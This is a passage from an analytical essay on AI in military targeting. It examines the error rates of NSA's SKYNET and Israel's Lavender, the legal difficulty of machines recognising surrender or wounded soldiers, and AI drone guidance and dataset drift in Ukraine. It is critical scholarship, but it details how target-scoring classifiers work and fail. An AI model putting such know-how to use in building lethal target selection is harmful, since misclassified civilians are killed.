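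No published document shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. The Benton Institute's summary of the Ars Technica article, published under the same title, quotes a former director of both the CIA and the NSA as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". This is good evidence that phone data contributed to some American strikes, but it does not identify the program or the other intelligence the attackers had. The slides fall well short of supporting the article's suggestion that thousands of innocent people may have died because of SKYNET. A suit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who believed his own government was trying to kill him, might have produced better evidence, but SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that a judge dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used the program.

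### What six officers said about Lavender

The evidence about Lavender is more direct but heavily disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the program in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly that April with the Hebrew news site Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting tools after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify what they said.

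According to these officers, the army had previously attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, it extended such attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing. But it had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. Lavender was supposed to identify them by giving almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained about 37,000 people.

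Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender, or a program built on the same technology, uses positive unlabelled learning. Ordinary supervised learning would need examples of both militants and non-militants, but the army had a list of people it considered militants and a much larger unclassified population, which included other militants. The software looks for whatever distinguishes the listed people from everyone else, then searches the population for others like them. This works well if the listed people are typical of all militants. If the army had mostly tracked senior figures, the people on its list probably weren't typical, and the software would have been looking for junior fighters based on their superiors' habits.

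Nobody outside the army knows exactly which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". The book's examples of features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. If Lavender used the last two, they would have become much weaker evidence once the war began, because Israel ordered more than a million people to leave their homes.

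About two weeks into the war, according to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list. Human Rights Watch calls this kind of machine learning largely "unsubstantiated guesswork", which seems too strong if the staff did the check properly. With 300 cases, for instance, the margin of sampling error would be only about three percentage points.

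If the sample was representative of the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked even by the army's own standard. That is about 0.16 per cent of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant, almost the same as SKYNET's false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent. Lavender's 10 per cent figure is higher because it is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. Lavender's list was more accurate than SKYNET's mainly because militants were much more common in Gaza (about 2 per cent of the population on a later army count) than al-Qaeda couriers were among Pakistan's phone users.

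The sampled accuracy rate of 90 per cent applied only to the threshold in use at the time. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". If, for example, a lower threshold added 5,000 people to the 37,000 and only 60 per cent of them were correctly marked, the accuracy of the whole list would fall only to about 86 per cent, but 2,000 of the added people would be wrongly marked as militants.

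### Twenty seconds for each target

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, because the military wings have no female members. This check could remove wrongly marked women but not wrongly marked men.

It also missed the error B. described as most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Another program, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool with this function. If the phone had changed hands, the score might still be right about the militant, but the bomb would hit the home of the person now carrying his phone. In Sari's terms, this is a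 failure of individuation, the step that connects a file to a physical target.

One officer defended the approach by saying that checking every junior militant would take too long in a war. B. added that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves some respect, since the analysts in the Kabul strike interpreted everything they saw according to what they expected. But the officers who set Lavender's threshold and decided who counted as an operative had lost friends too, and B. said that superiors were shouting at them for more targets. The software felt no emotion, but it applied choices that these officers had made under grief and pressure.

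Another source said that, under the protocol, an officer who was unsure about a particular target could proceed because "statistically it's fine". That is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify each target, which would at least include reading the man's file.

The accounts differ on timing. +972 dates the general approval of Lavender to about two weeks after the war began, but an officer called E. said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another officer recalled the list expanding to tens of thousands only after ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have remembered a chaotic period differently, but it remains unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked.

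### The Israeli military's reply

The army rejected most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied that it uses any AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. It said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that commanders must assess the expected civilian harm for each strike.

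The public evidence favours the officers' account that the army had software for scoring people. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that learned from known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. The army had first used it in 2021, and it had helped to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The lecture did not name Lavender, so the army could be right that Lavender is a database and still have used another program to score people. In that case, its statement that it has no system that tries to predict who is a terrorist would be wrong.

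Both accounts of supervision could be accurate, since the army described its rules and the officers described their practice. The lecturer, too, insisted that people made the decisions. Human Rights Watch could not establish when the army used these tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that such software could in theory make analysts more accurate, but finds no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Strike logs showing how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of this dispute.

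### Who counts as an operative

Even if the army's 90 per cent figure was correct and analysts checked every name, the figure would show only how closely Lavender matched the army's own idea of an operative, not whether that idea is lawful.

+972 describes the sample in two ways. In one passage, the staff checked for "affiliation with Hamas", and in another, the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many people who had nothing to do with fighting. One source asked whether a man counted as an operative if he helped Hamas without a salary, or if he had left the organisation. B. said the definition was sometimes broader, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who run rescue services. He said these people "don't really endanger soldiers".

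The training data also reflected a broad definition of a Hamas operative. According to someone who worked with the data science team, it included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, as examples of operatives. Software trained on these examples would have treated similar calling patterns in other people as a sign of militancy.

The army's public definition is narrower than that. In a statement to the Guardian, it described members of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", and civilians who directly participate in hostilities as lawful targets. This definition is close to Schmitt's position on membership and would make a cook in the military wing a lawful target. The Red Cross would require a continuous combat function.

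In a hypothetical group of 100 marked people, ten have no connection with Hamas, five are civil defence workers, 15 belong to the military wing but only cook or keep accounts, and 70 fight. If the army counts the civil defence workers as operatives, its sample shows an error rate of 10 per cent. The rate is 15 per cent under Schmitt's standard and 30 per cent under the Red Cross standard. Checking ten times as many files would make the army's estimate more precise but no closer to the other two rates.

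Human Rights Watch raises a related objection that Lavender's grounds for suspicion come from patterns in surveillance data and not from the law of war. Any classifier relies on patterns in data rather than legal criteria, including one that recognises tanks, but this matters more when the proxy for being a militant is membership of a WhatsApp group that may include many innocent people.

### Later evidence from Gaza

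In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that a classified Israeli database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably. Gaza's Health Ministry had by then recorded about 53,000 deaths. If the 8,900 were the only militants among the dead, 83 per cent were civilians.

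That assumption is uncertain. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the database left out militants the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the Health Ministry's total may also be too low. The army's first reply did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without explaining why.

Lavender's error rate cannbe calculated from the casualty figures, because they cover deaths from every kind of attack and the investigation never mentions the program. Even strikes that each killed one correctly identified militant and five civilians in the same building could have produced the same proportion, with civilians making up 83 per cent of the dead. The officers said in 2024 that the army had at times allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, and that it usually attacked such people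 at home with unguided bombs. The army denies setting such limits by category. If the officers are right, those decisions may have killed many more civilians than the software's mistakes did.

The database would be more useful for checking Lavender name by name, but the journalists received only totals. Sources said that it drew on membership documents captured from the armed groups, the sort of evidence Schmitt meant when he argued that membership is sometimes beyond doubt. The journalists could not verify those documents, but they found signs that reports from the field were less reliable than the database. One battalion in Rafah recorded as terrorists about 100 people it had killed, although one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed.

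The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) bases that figure on data from Acled, an independent conflict monitor, for the six months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) reports that the Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. A month earlier, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000, after disputing the ministry's figures for much of the war, but that total does not show how many of the dead were militants.

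The documentary *NAZA*, which appeared in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers (Abraham and Szor, 2026, *‘NAZA’*). One recalled hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home and still cleared the attack. The film is only partly independent of the 2024 report, because its directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and argues that the film presents a system for limiting casualties as a plan for mass killing. Armies are legally expected to estimate civilian deaths before a strike, and the officers object to how many deaths the army then accepted.

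In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates the law of war. Ben Daniel argues that targeting software removed a shortage of targets that had limited earlier bombing, and that a law which examines attacks one at a time barely addresses the total. In the first 35 days of the war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Not all of those targets came from Lavender, and the government wanted a larger bombing campaign anyway. But if slow human checks used to limit the number of attacks, automating them removes that limit, even if the software is as accurate as the analysts were.

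### From a scored list to an autonomous weapon

Neither program provides an error rate for autonomous weapons. No documented strike can be attributed to SKYNET, and the main figures for Lavender come from disputed testimony about a list that people used very permissively. An autonomous weapon that used the same list but was strictly barred from attacking occupied houses might have killed fewer civilians than Lavender's users reportedly did.

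The Harpy is a better comparison. An army could build a similar munition that circled over a town and dived on the signal of any phone whose owner had scored above 90. It could be very good at finding the right phone. But while a radar's signal comes from the activity that makes it a target, a phone's signal is the same whether the person carrying it is a fighter, a rescue worker with a similar pattern of calls or a boy who has borrowed it from his father. Lavender's officers could have looked for other evidence, though by their own account they seldom did, whereas nobody could do so once the munition was out of contact.

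## Recognising surrender and wounds

A soldier in uniform is easier to classify than anyone on Lavender's list, because his clothes show which army he belongs to. But he can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects him once he is hors de combat, until he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Suppose a soldier shoots at a patrol, is shot in the thigh, faints from loss of blood, then comes round and reaches for his rifle. He was a lawful target while he was shooting, protected while he was unconscious, and a lawful target again when he reached for the rifle, perhaps all within a minute.

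A badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a target, but one who can no longer defend himself is protected, even if he has not signalled surrender and his rifle is beside him. The ICRC points out that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to get medical care. From above, a man crawling towards the enemy for help could look like an attacker.

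### No agreed sign of surrender

Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, searched treaties and military manuals for the act that counts as surrender. The treaties do not specify one. Buchan derived a three-part test from state practice. The person must do something that clearly shows they are leaving the fight, the enemy must reasonably be able to notice it, and the person must then submit unconditionally to their captor's orders.

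The most widely accepted sign of surrender is laying down one's weapons and raising one's hands. But the ICRC's commentary on the protocol also allows a soldier caught by surprise to surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon, which a simple classifier could miss. According to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), a tank commander might surrender by turning the main gun away and ordering the crew out, but aircrews have no universally accepted way to surrender.

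States disagree most about the white flag, which some armies treat as surrender and others as a request to negotiate. The British manual of 2004 gives the flag only one legal meaning, a wish to communicate, but notes that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small groups display it. Buchan concludes that too few states accept the flag for it to count as a legal sign of surrender, and worries that some armies are teaching their soldiers to surrender with a signal the enemy may not honour.

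It can also be unclear which soldiers a white flag covers. At Goose Green, during the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Argentine fire killed all three. The incident is still disputed, but apparently one group wanted to surrender and another, which may not have known about the flag, did not. Even a camera system that recognised the flag perfectly could not have determined from it which soldiers were surrendering.

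Movement is no more reliable as a guide. Retreat is not surrender, so a soldier running away remains a lawful target, while one walking towards the enemy may be protected. Jasutis and colleagues set an exercise in which 40 soldiers lay down their weapons and approach from 200 metres away. At 50 metres, 20 of them start to run. They may be attacking or fleeing fire from their own side. Judging which depends partly on whether their captors had told them to walk slowly, and a video frame would not show a shouted order. If the context suggests a trick, Jasutis and colleagues would permit an attack on the runners, but not on those among the other 20 who clearly still mean to surrender.

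### Sparrow's argument about intentions

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined the problem in detail when few others had. He focuses on ethics and leaves the legal questions to lawyers. He concedes a good deal to the designers of autonomous weapons, for instance that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But that profile would not show whether a soldier had left cover and put his hands up, and it would even match one who had just dropped his rifle at his feet.

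Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because the signs of surrender vary. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control. He also intends to show this so plainly that the enemy would be negligent to miss it. People are good at reading such intentions in each other, and Sparrow expected machines to need decades to come close to human ability.

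Feigned surrender makes real surrender harder to recognise. It is a form of perfidy, the illegal abuse of an enemy's trust in the law's protections. Soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering if they have good reason to suspect a trick. If a weapon always spared people with raised hands, soldiers could exploit it by raising their hands when it arrived and going back to fighting when it left. If the same unit raised its hands again, the weapon would have to determine that both surrenders were false before attacking.

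Sparrow adds that most such weapons could not take prisoners. Soldiers who had honestly surrendered to a machine might be entitled to rejoin the war if nobody came to collect them within a reasonable time. Armies that knew this might come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

Sparrow considers three standards a machine might have to meet in recognising surrender: the actual record of soldiers in the field, what one can reasonably expect of a conscientious soldier, and near perfection. If ordinary soldiers wrongly attacked 20 of every 100 surrendering enemies and conscientious ones attacked five, a machine that attacked ten would meet only the first standard. Sparrow does not choose between them, though he thinks people who regard protection as a right of the surrendering soldier should demand at least the second.

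The risk of attacking soldiers who have surrendered also depends on the time between launch and impact. Sparrow describes weapons as being on a "tight" or "long" leash. If a munition strikes 30 seconds after launch, the targets have little time to surrender, and the person who fires it can check them first, as with an artillery shell. A munition that circles for hours may encounter soldiers who surrendered long after anyone last checked.

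Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argued more broadly to the negotiators in Geneva that the judgment needed to tell wounded or surrendering fighters from dangerous ones cannot be coded, because designers would have to specify every relevant condition in advance. Machine learning has weakened this objection, since engineers no longer have to write a rule for what a wounded fighter looks like. She also argued that a simulation can show that software meets its specification, but not that it will work in combat against people trying to defeat it, and that objection has held up better.

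### Defenceless against which weapon?

Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that soldiers can be hors de combat even when they are healthy, armed and unwilling to surrender. They rely on the words "in the power of an adverse Party" in Article 41. In their main example, a coalition tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War meets an Iraqi platoon alone in the desert. The Iraqis have only rifles, which cannot harm the tanks, and no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that the tank crews may drive past, disarm the Iraqis or capture them, but may not simply shoot them.

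If coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis become lawful targets because they can now kill someone, even though they are more outgunned than before. Umbrello and Wood conclude that the test is whether a soldier is powerless to harm his enemy, not whether he can defend himself. This lets them accept air strikes in support of ground troops, even though the people targeted usually have no defence against aircraft.

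The same reasoning would apply to an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader. If the drone passes over a heavily armed company in the hills that cannot reach it, those fighters are arguably protected. The same fighters are lawful targets if the drone is escorting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground. Because the fighters look the same in both cases, software that identified targets by appearance could not apply the rule. It would also need data on where its own side's troops were and what weapons could hurt them.

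This protection is much wider than the one armies recognise, and Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to the objection that troops on a supply train far from the front are lawful targets, even though they are powerless for the moment. Umbrello and Wood reply only that the law is already inconsistent, because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in fighting but not one asleep in his barracks. The rule on retreat is an even bigger problem for them. Armies may attack retreating soldiers because they can return to fight, and the company in the hills could too.

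Umbrello and Wood do not insist that the Iraqi platoon in their example must be hors de combat, and they drop the claim if the tank crews have any doubt about the platoon's weapons. A narrower version of their argument is more persuasive. Buchan also accepts that a soldier can be so completely in an enemy's power that he is protected before anyone takes hold of him. A lone man with an empty rifle, cornered by an armed robot, might qualify.

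The practical conclusion in the 2021 article does not depend on the wider claim. Once an army has captured a city, it has many more people in its power than it did during the assault, and districts may change hands from day to day. Umbrello and Wood therefore want commanders to be able to change an autonomous weapon's targeting rules quickly during an operation, since no fixed rule would suit every weapon type or battle.

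### Agreed signals

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* later replied to arguments like Sparrow's. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the enemy has to recognise the expression, not infer what the soldier is thinking. Laying down a rifle and raising both hands are visible patterns. Wood argues that machines can recognise them reliably and that some autonomous platforms already do.

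The best-known example is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for South Korea's border with the North. Journalists reported that it could recognise raised arms as surrender, but disagreed about whether it could fire without an operator's approval. The reported ability to recognise surrender means little without an error rate for people who are in fog, half hidden or able to raise only one arm. A fortified border is also among the easiest places to recognise and accept a surrender, because the camera is fixed, few people should be there, and soldiers are close enough to take a prisoner.

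Agreed signals partly solve the problem of feigned surrender. An army does not break the law if its weapon spares someone who is feigning, although it may suffer losses as a result. Buchan's requirement of submission can also be tested by observing behaviour rather than inferring intent. In Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State fighters who claimed to be surrendering to come out in small groups. The fighters refused, and their surrender turned out to be cover for a mass suicide attack. An autonomous weapon with a loudspeaker could give the same instruction and detect whether people obeyed, but it would still have trouble identifying a fighter who obeyed every order while hiding a grenade.

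Sparrow considers having military units carry "surrender beacons", which would be far easier for a machine to detect than a gesture. An unconscious soldier, though, could not switch one on and would be left unprotected. Designers could make the beacon start automatically when its wearer stopped moving, but it would then also protect a sniper lying in wait.

### Surrendering to a drone

Armies have disagreed about whether a person can surrender to a machine, or even to a crewed aircraft. In a US military log from the Iraq war that WikiLeaks published in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck "wanting to surrender". A military lawyer advised that people "cannot surrender to aircraft", and the crew killed both men. Adam Roberts, a scholar of the laws of war, called this advice "dogmatic and wrong".

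The American law of war manual makes protection depend on whether the enemy can feasibly accept the surrender. For example, if the crew of an anti-aircraft gun fire at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before another attacks, the second cannot land to take them prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because Article 41 protects a person as soon as he has clearly expressed his intention to surrender. They also cite a Harvard manual on air warfare, under which a unit that cannot escort its prisoners to a camp must release them unharmed. On that reading, forces using a drone would have to spare soldiers who surrender to it, even if it could not hold them prisoner. Under the American condition, soldiers facing a drone would have much less protection if no troops were nearby to capture them.

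Soldiers have surrendered to drones since at least 1991, when Iraqis on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled to an unarmed American Pioneer that was assessing damage from naval gunfire. Coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner.

Ukraine has set up a procedure for surrendering to a drone. Under its "I Want to Live" project, a Russian soldier calls a hotline, gives his personal details and receives coordinates for a meeting. He waits there until he sees the drone, then raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him and leads him slowly to Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another. By January 2023, according to the project's spokesman, the hotline was receiving 200 to 300 calls a day, and requests to surrender through all channels had passed 4,000. These figures do not show how many soldiers reached Ukrainian troops.

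In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. People controlled those machines remotely, and Jasutis and colleagues stress that human operators, not artificial intelligence, also run the hotline's drones. None of these cases is therefore evidence that software can recognise surrender.

Surrenders to Ukrainian drones are good evidence that people can surrender without an enemy soldier in front of them. Ukraine's surrender hotline also removes most of the ambiguity, since the operator knows in advance who is coming, where, and what gesture he will make. Software could probably recognise the gesture under those conditions. A soldier whom a drone surprises in a trench has arranged nothing beforehand, and a badly wounded one may be unable to walk to a meeting point. A drone can approach a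 man who may be faking surrender without putting a soldier at risk, but the Ukrainian soldiers who receive him still have to search him.

### Holding fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that because an army can replace robots, they could hold fire in doubtful situations where a soldier would shoot for fear of being killed. John Canning, an early American writer on armed robots whom Sparrow discusses, went further and proposed limiting what robots may attack. One option was to let them strike only forces that were firing at that moment.

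A rule that allows an autonomous weapon to attack only people who are firing works well for the wounded. The weapon wouldn't attack a man who is unconscious or screaming in pain, because he isn't firing, and it wouldn't have to diagnose him. It would still have to identify who fired, which is difficult if a casualty is lying next to a machine-gunner.

The restriction also limits what a feigned surrender can achieve. A soldier who raises his hands and then shoots becomes a target by shooting, and he may have destroyed only a machine. But he can stop firing whenever the weapon appears and start again when it leaves. Sparrow regards this as legitimate, because trying to escape a stronger enemy's attention is not perfidy. He thinks the restriction would remove much of the military value of autonomous weapons, though a machine that stopped the enemy from firing just by circling overhead would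 still help the troops below.

Waiting is riskier when the machine is guarding soldiers, because they could be attacked while it checks whether a man is reaching for a rifle or putting one down. A small munition that destroys itself in attacking also cannot wait long, because its battery will run out.

### The record of human soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that soldiers often fail at this task too. *Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) compares these weapons with human soldiers. After Iraqis pretended to surrender and then ambushed US Marines in 2003, American troops became far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering. In Sri Lanka's civil war, the head of the army said in 2001 that Tamil Tiger units had so often hidden suicide bombers among surrendering fighters that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.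 They shot Tigers on sight instead. A machine would not feel this fear, but its commanders might respond to the same ambushes by changing its settings.

Even at close range, people sometimes cannot tell whether someone is surrendering. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, an insurgent leader named Tamás Kaszás was carrying a hidden handgun. A fellow insurgent told him to hand it over, a quarrel followed, and he drew the gun from his coat. An officer ordered his men to fire. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights found that Kaszás had not clearly signalled surrender and that he had drawn the gun "with unknown intentions". He may have meant to give it up, but a better camera would not have shown whether he did.

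The law accounts for such limits by judging attackers on the information reasonably available to them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before firing, with a pilot making repeated passes overhead, who has almost no way of knowing whom he wounded on the first pass. The law expects more of the infantryman. By the same reasoning, the article says, expectations of an autonomous weapon depend on its sensors and distance from the fighting, and even a very limited one may be lawful for some critical missions.

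Because people choose the sensors, an army could reduce its obligations by fitting a worse camera if poor information always lowered the standard. The duty to take feasible precautions should prevent this. Buchan thinks a commander who has night-vision goggles or good binoculars may have to use them to check for surrender, provided that the delay does not compromise the mission. A commander with two types of drone might also have to send the one whose camera can show whether a man is wounded. A small drone hovering a few metres above a trench is in a position more like an infantryman's than a pilot's.

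Criminal liability is narrower than the prohibition in Article 41. Umbrello and Wood note that attacking someone who is hors de combat is a war crime under the protocol only if the attacker knows of that status. A weapon that failed to detect a surrender could therefore cause a violation of Article 41 for which nobody was criminally liable, because no person had seen the surrender.

### What machines can see

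Computer vision no longer has the limits Sparrow described in 2015, when he wrote that even the best systems could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light. Software can now find the joints of a human body in ordinary video, and once it has located the wrists and shoulders, it can check for raised arms with simple geometry. It is harder for software to work out what a whole scene means.

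Even software that usually recognises raised arms may not protect a surrendering man, because he may meet several weapons before anyone takes him prisoner. Suppose each drone has a 95 per cent chance of recognising his gesture. If ten drones find him one after another and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks him is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Drones with identical software would tend to make the same mistakes, so they might all recognise his gesture or all miss it. An army could program every drone to hold fire once any of them had detected a surrender, but this would work only if the drones could still communicate.

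Large general-purpose models normally run in data centres, but a small drone out of radio contact can run only what its own computer and battery can support. A small program trained only to find raised hands might do that better than a general model, but it would probably do worse in cases its designers had not anticipated, such as a man holding up one arm because the other is broken.

An autonomous weapon's ability to recognise intent and injury needs to be tested separately. A useful test would include pairs of scenes that look alike but differ legally, such as a sleeping soldier and an unconscious one, or a man bending to put down a rifle and another bending to pick one up. Actors could perform these scenes, so the testers would know the right answers. Footage from real strikes would be more realistic but much harder to label, because if a weapon kills a man who was lying still, there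 may be no way to find out whether he was unconscious or waiting to shoot.

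## Drones in Ukraine and targets that change after training

Recognition software can pass every test and still become unreliable, because an army uses it on newer images than the ones it was trained on. In Ukraine, both sides put such software on large numbers of cheap drones, and both change their equipment's appearance to defeat it.

### Locking on and searching

Most of this software only guides a drone to a target that a pilot has already chosen. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot selects an object on the drone's camera feed, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Trench Art, a blog, dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing ones. According to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*,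 Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, citing a British forces broadcaster, reports that the software works over the last several hundred metres and can lock onto people as well as vehicles.

A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target. In Sari's terms, the pilot has done the individuation. The software only has to keep tracking the target, but it sometimes fails. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle and then veered away at the last minute.

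Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, which a shadow or a row of trees can break up. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules for about $70 each, told the Kyiv Independent that his newer software recognises the target itself as it passes through shadows and treelines. That should mean fewer lost targets, but it may also introduce a new error, since software that recognises lorries could switch to a different lorry among the trees.

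Russian drones work in much the same way. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that an operator still has to determine the target, but the drone is increasingly able to pursue it from there.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) summarises the best evidence of drones finding targets unaided, a Ukrainian defence ministry statement. According to the statement, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid on the map, where the onboard computer takes over. The computer works out the drone's position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then searches the video for patterns it has learned. It puts a tracking marker on a vehicle that matches, and the drone dives.

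The ministry's description does not mention anyone approving the marked vehicle as a target. Yet Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts choosing the grid as that decision. Even so, a drone that works as described is an autonomous weapon under the broad definition, because its operator knows the area and the type of target but not which vehicle the drone will hit.

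It is unclear how often this happens. After more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, Euromaidan Press concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. One interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not carry out the whole process alone. On 21 November 2026, NPR's *Killer robots* still described humans as "albeit very remotely, in control for now". The ministry's June statement claims more than any of these sources, and the officials who made it have reason to impress both Russia and their own allies.

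### Object classes and combat footage

Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can identify a tank, a vehicle or a human, "but not more than that". It cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Of the three classes it can identify, only "tank" comes close to a legal category.

The training images come largely from combat. Thousands of drones record terabytes of video a day, and developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling the useful parts is among the most expensive stages of the work. Ukraine stores much of its data in shared systems such as Delta, its battle management software, and Stepanenko considers this an advantage over Russia. Image quality is a weakness because most of the footage, according to Bondar, comes from cheap analogue cameras, and a target only a few pixels wide is hard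 to detect.

Combat footage is probably also unrepresentative, which better cameras would not fix. Crews film where they expect to find the enemy, and many civilians have left those areas. An annotator can label almost any lorry a few kilometres from the trenches as military and be right. The ministry now wants to hit Russian logistics up to 200 kilometres behind the front, where a much larger share of the lorries may belong to farmers and shopkeepers. Software trained on front-line footage would tend to classify those lorries as military too.

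Manufacturers' figures do not show how well the software recognises targets that have changed since it was trained. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. On Hipp's screen, some nearer vehicles scored up to 90 per cent and more distant ones scored less. The program generates these scores itself, and they mean little until someone has checked their calibration. Azhnyuk claims that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. That figure measures how often drones reached objects that pilots had selected, so it does not show whether the software could have selected them.

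An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. He is more believable than the manufacturers because he had nothing to sell, but he gave no numbers.

Neither he nor the manufacturers said how far accuracy falls when conditions change. An army could measure this by running the same program on comparable footage from July and January. If the program found 90 of 100 tanks in summer and 72 of 100 in winter, it would clearly be less accurate in winter. But with so few tanks, the true drop could be from about 7 to 29 percentage points. The army would need far more winter footage, with reliable labels, to measure the drop more precisely.

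### Input drift and concept drift

Let x be what a sensor records, such as an image of a vehicle, and y the category the vehicle belongs to, such as "military" or "civilian". The combinations that an army meets follow a joint probability distribution, which one can split into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, and P(y | x) is the probability that something that looks like x belongs to category y. Training fits a program to both as they were when people collected and labelled the footage, and either can change afterwards.

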